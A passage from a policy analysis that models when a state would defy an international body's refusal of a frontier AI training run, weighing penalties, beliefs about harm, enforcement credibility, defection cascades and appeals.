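Their reassuring result may not extend to AI. In the model, the two states divide something of fixed total value, so arming wastes resources and otherwise changes only each state's share. A frontier model might also create wealth or cure diseases, in which case A might prefer open competition to any division the others could offer. An article in War on the Rocks raises another doubt. Some arms agreements rest partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and a race that could give one side a lasting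 monopoly may not offer that basis for restraint.

In the model, the monitoring state rewards compliance with better terms, a useful idea that A's formula leaves out. Suppose complying is worth *c* to A instead of zero, perhaps because members share chips or access to approved models. A then defects only if its gain exceeds its cost plus *c*. For the great power facing a certain penalty of 30, any *c* above 3 would deter defection. If that penalty had only a 50 per cent chance, *c* would have to exceed 16.5.

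### When A does not believe the danger

The international body may refuse a run because it expects terrible harm, but only A's own estimate of that harm counts in A's decision. If the body puts *H* at 50 and A's government puts it at 2, A's expected loss is 79.6, and A should start the run.

Disputes will tend to involve this kind of disagreement. The national regulator has already approved the run, or the government wants it, so the officials who matter probably think the danger is small. A government that shared the body's fear would rarely have applied. An average estimate of *H* across all governments would therefore overstate how much fear restrains those that fight a refusal.

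Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show how much depends on such beliefs. In their model, two states choose whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the perceived cost of catastrophe can exceed the value of a safe win. The model has four possible situations:

- If both states see a high enough cost, both pause out of self-interest.
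- If the cost looks low, especially when the states are nearly level, both race.
- In between, a mutual pause and a mutual race can each be stable, and trust decides which happens.
- If the leader fears catastrophe more than the gap with its rival warrants racing, it pauses while the laggard races.

The smaller the advantage from winning, the less harm a state has to expect from a catastrophe before pausing becomes attractive. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing expert statements and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until someone shows it is safe. Polls are weak evidence about what a president or a party leadership believes during a crisis. The model also assumes that a state that pauses has no risk of causing a catastrophe itself, which a government facing a secret rival might dispute.

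Finke expects states that strongly believe in the danger to accept more intrusion. He cites the nuclear age as a precedent, when President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. He also expects governments to revise their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than in other fields. A could therefore sign the treaty when it estimates *H* at 40 and receive its first refusal when it estimates *H* at 5.

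A body that wants to raise A's estimate should send its evidence with the refusal, including any test results from smaller models. If that raises A's estimate from 2 to 5, A's cost rises from 79.6 to 82, and complying becomes the better choice. Persuasion costs less than sanctions and does not depend on other governments following through, though A may distrust evidence from B's inspectors.

### Whether the others would follow through

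A's formula treats *r* and *s* as fixed, but they depend on governments that will make their own calculations later. If five governments must all apply a sanction, and each has an independent 85 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all five act is 44 per cent, barely above A's break-even point. At 80 per cent each, it drops to 33 per cent, and A defects. Sanctions from fewer than five governments would still hurt A, so this example somewhat exaggerates the problem.

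Punishing A also becomes less attractive once A has the model, because sanctions cannot undo the training and A may be a more dangerous enemy. The interwar naval limits are a precedent for weak enforcement. Japan broke them systematically and often secretly, and one of its cruisers exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. The United States missed most of these violations, and domestic politics held back its response to those that officials knew about or suspected, according to research cited by Downs and colleagues.

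The threat to resume training may not be credible. Gan calculates that a state that catches a cheat would restart only if the strategic position it would recover is worth more than the added development cost and the added risk of catastrophe. In the basic example, the recovered position is worth 1.2 and the added cost and risk total 0.8, so the threat is credible. In a much more dangerous scenario, where a full race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather wait. Its threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement works only from then until about month 10.

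If B thinks a second model would be very dangerous, and A knows this, A might lower *s* to 0.3. If A shared B's fear and put *H* at 40, its total cost would be 86, and that fear would deter it. But if A put *H* at 5, its total cost would be only 58. The treaty therefore deters A least when the other parties fear a second model and A does not.

Automatic penalties and laws that members pass in advance can raise *r*, because a government then has to act to stop the penalty. They do less to raise *s*, because no legal drafting can make B willing to start a run that B thinks might kill its own citizens.

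### When one exit prompts another

If A starts its run, the calculation changes for everyone else. Suppose B has the same numbers as A in the first case, so that complying beats defecting by 6. Once A is training, B no longer risks provoking A into a race. If A was the only rival that mattered, *sR* drops to zero and B's expected loss falls from 86 to 44, while its gain stays at 80. Defecting now beats complying by 36, even if A's run has not made B more afraid. In practice B would probably be more afraid, which would raise *V*.

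Penalties also weaken, because A and B are unlikely to punish anyone else for doing what they are doing. If they had supplied half of the penalty of 80, a third state with the same numbers would face a total cost of only about 26. Most countries have no cluster large enough to take advantage of this, but they might still leave, or ignore the export controls, to buy chips from A.

The prospect of a cascade also helps to prevent the first defection. *sR* represents the cascade A anticipates, and it makes up almost half of A's expected loss. A treaty can therefore look very stable until someone defects, then collapse within weeks. Gan finds that a mutual race remains possible even when the conditions for cooperation hold, so merely expecting others to race could be enough to start one.

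Small differences between members can decide how far a cascade goes. Suppose A leaves a treaty that has nine other members, one of which would leave after a single departure, another after two, and so on up to nine. A's exit then leads all the others to leave. But if the member that would have left after two departures waits for three instead, only A and one other state leave, even though the two treaties would have looked almost identical beforehand.

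Past exits from international organisations are a limited guide to whether states would stay in an AI treaty. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that exits do not usually spread, though a powerful state's exit raises the risk that others will follow. But the organisations they studied rarely asked members to forgo something that would be most valuable to whichever state got it first. An AI treaty does, so exits from it would probably spread more easily than their average suggests, though no past case establishes how much more easily.

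The design of the chips affects how quickly states can defect. Aarne and Petrie warn that an agreement that relies only on verification could unravel suddenly, because members keep large clusters that they can switch to forbidden work at once. Rules built into the chips would slow this switch. But a state that found a way around the rules would gain a bigger lead, since the rules would still restrict its rivals' chips. They suggest that a state that commits a small violation could rebuild trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections.

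The limited matching run in the draft response clause could also slow a cascade, because B could respond to A without leaving the treaty. This works only if a third member does not treat B's run as another departure, so the treaty should state that a matching run does not entitle any other member to start one.

### When the refusal is wrong

The body will sometimes refuse a run that is both safe and valuable. Suppose the model is worth 120 and A correctly puts the harm at 2. A's expected gain is then 96 and its cost 79.6, so defecting leaves A better off by 16.4. If other governments also think the refusal was a mistake, they will be less willing to punish A. With *r* at 0.3, A's net gain from defecting rises to 30.8.

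B's cheating has a similar effect. If B is secretly training, A falls behind by complying, so the refused model is worth more to A. *sR* also shrinks, because B is already doing what A's defection would provoke. A would be just as inclined to defect if it mistakenly believed that B was cheating.

Larger penalties could deter defection in these cases, but they would punish A for resisting a wrong decision, and governments that foresee this may not join. A quick appeal is a better remedy. Suppose an appeal delays the run enough to reduce the model's value from 120 to 110, but winning would let A finish without incurring penalties or provoking rivals. If A loses, it can still defect, which would then be worth 8.4. Under these assumptions, A should appeal first if it thinks its chance of winning is above about 8 per cent.

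The appeal helps by correcting mistaken refusals before A acts on them. If A loses the appeal, it is still better off defecting, so the appeal does not deter it. If reviewers almost never overturned a refusal, the appeal would help little, and A would learn to skip it.
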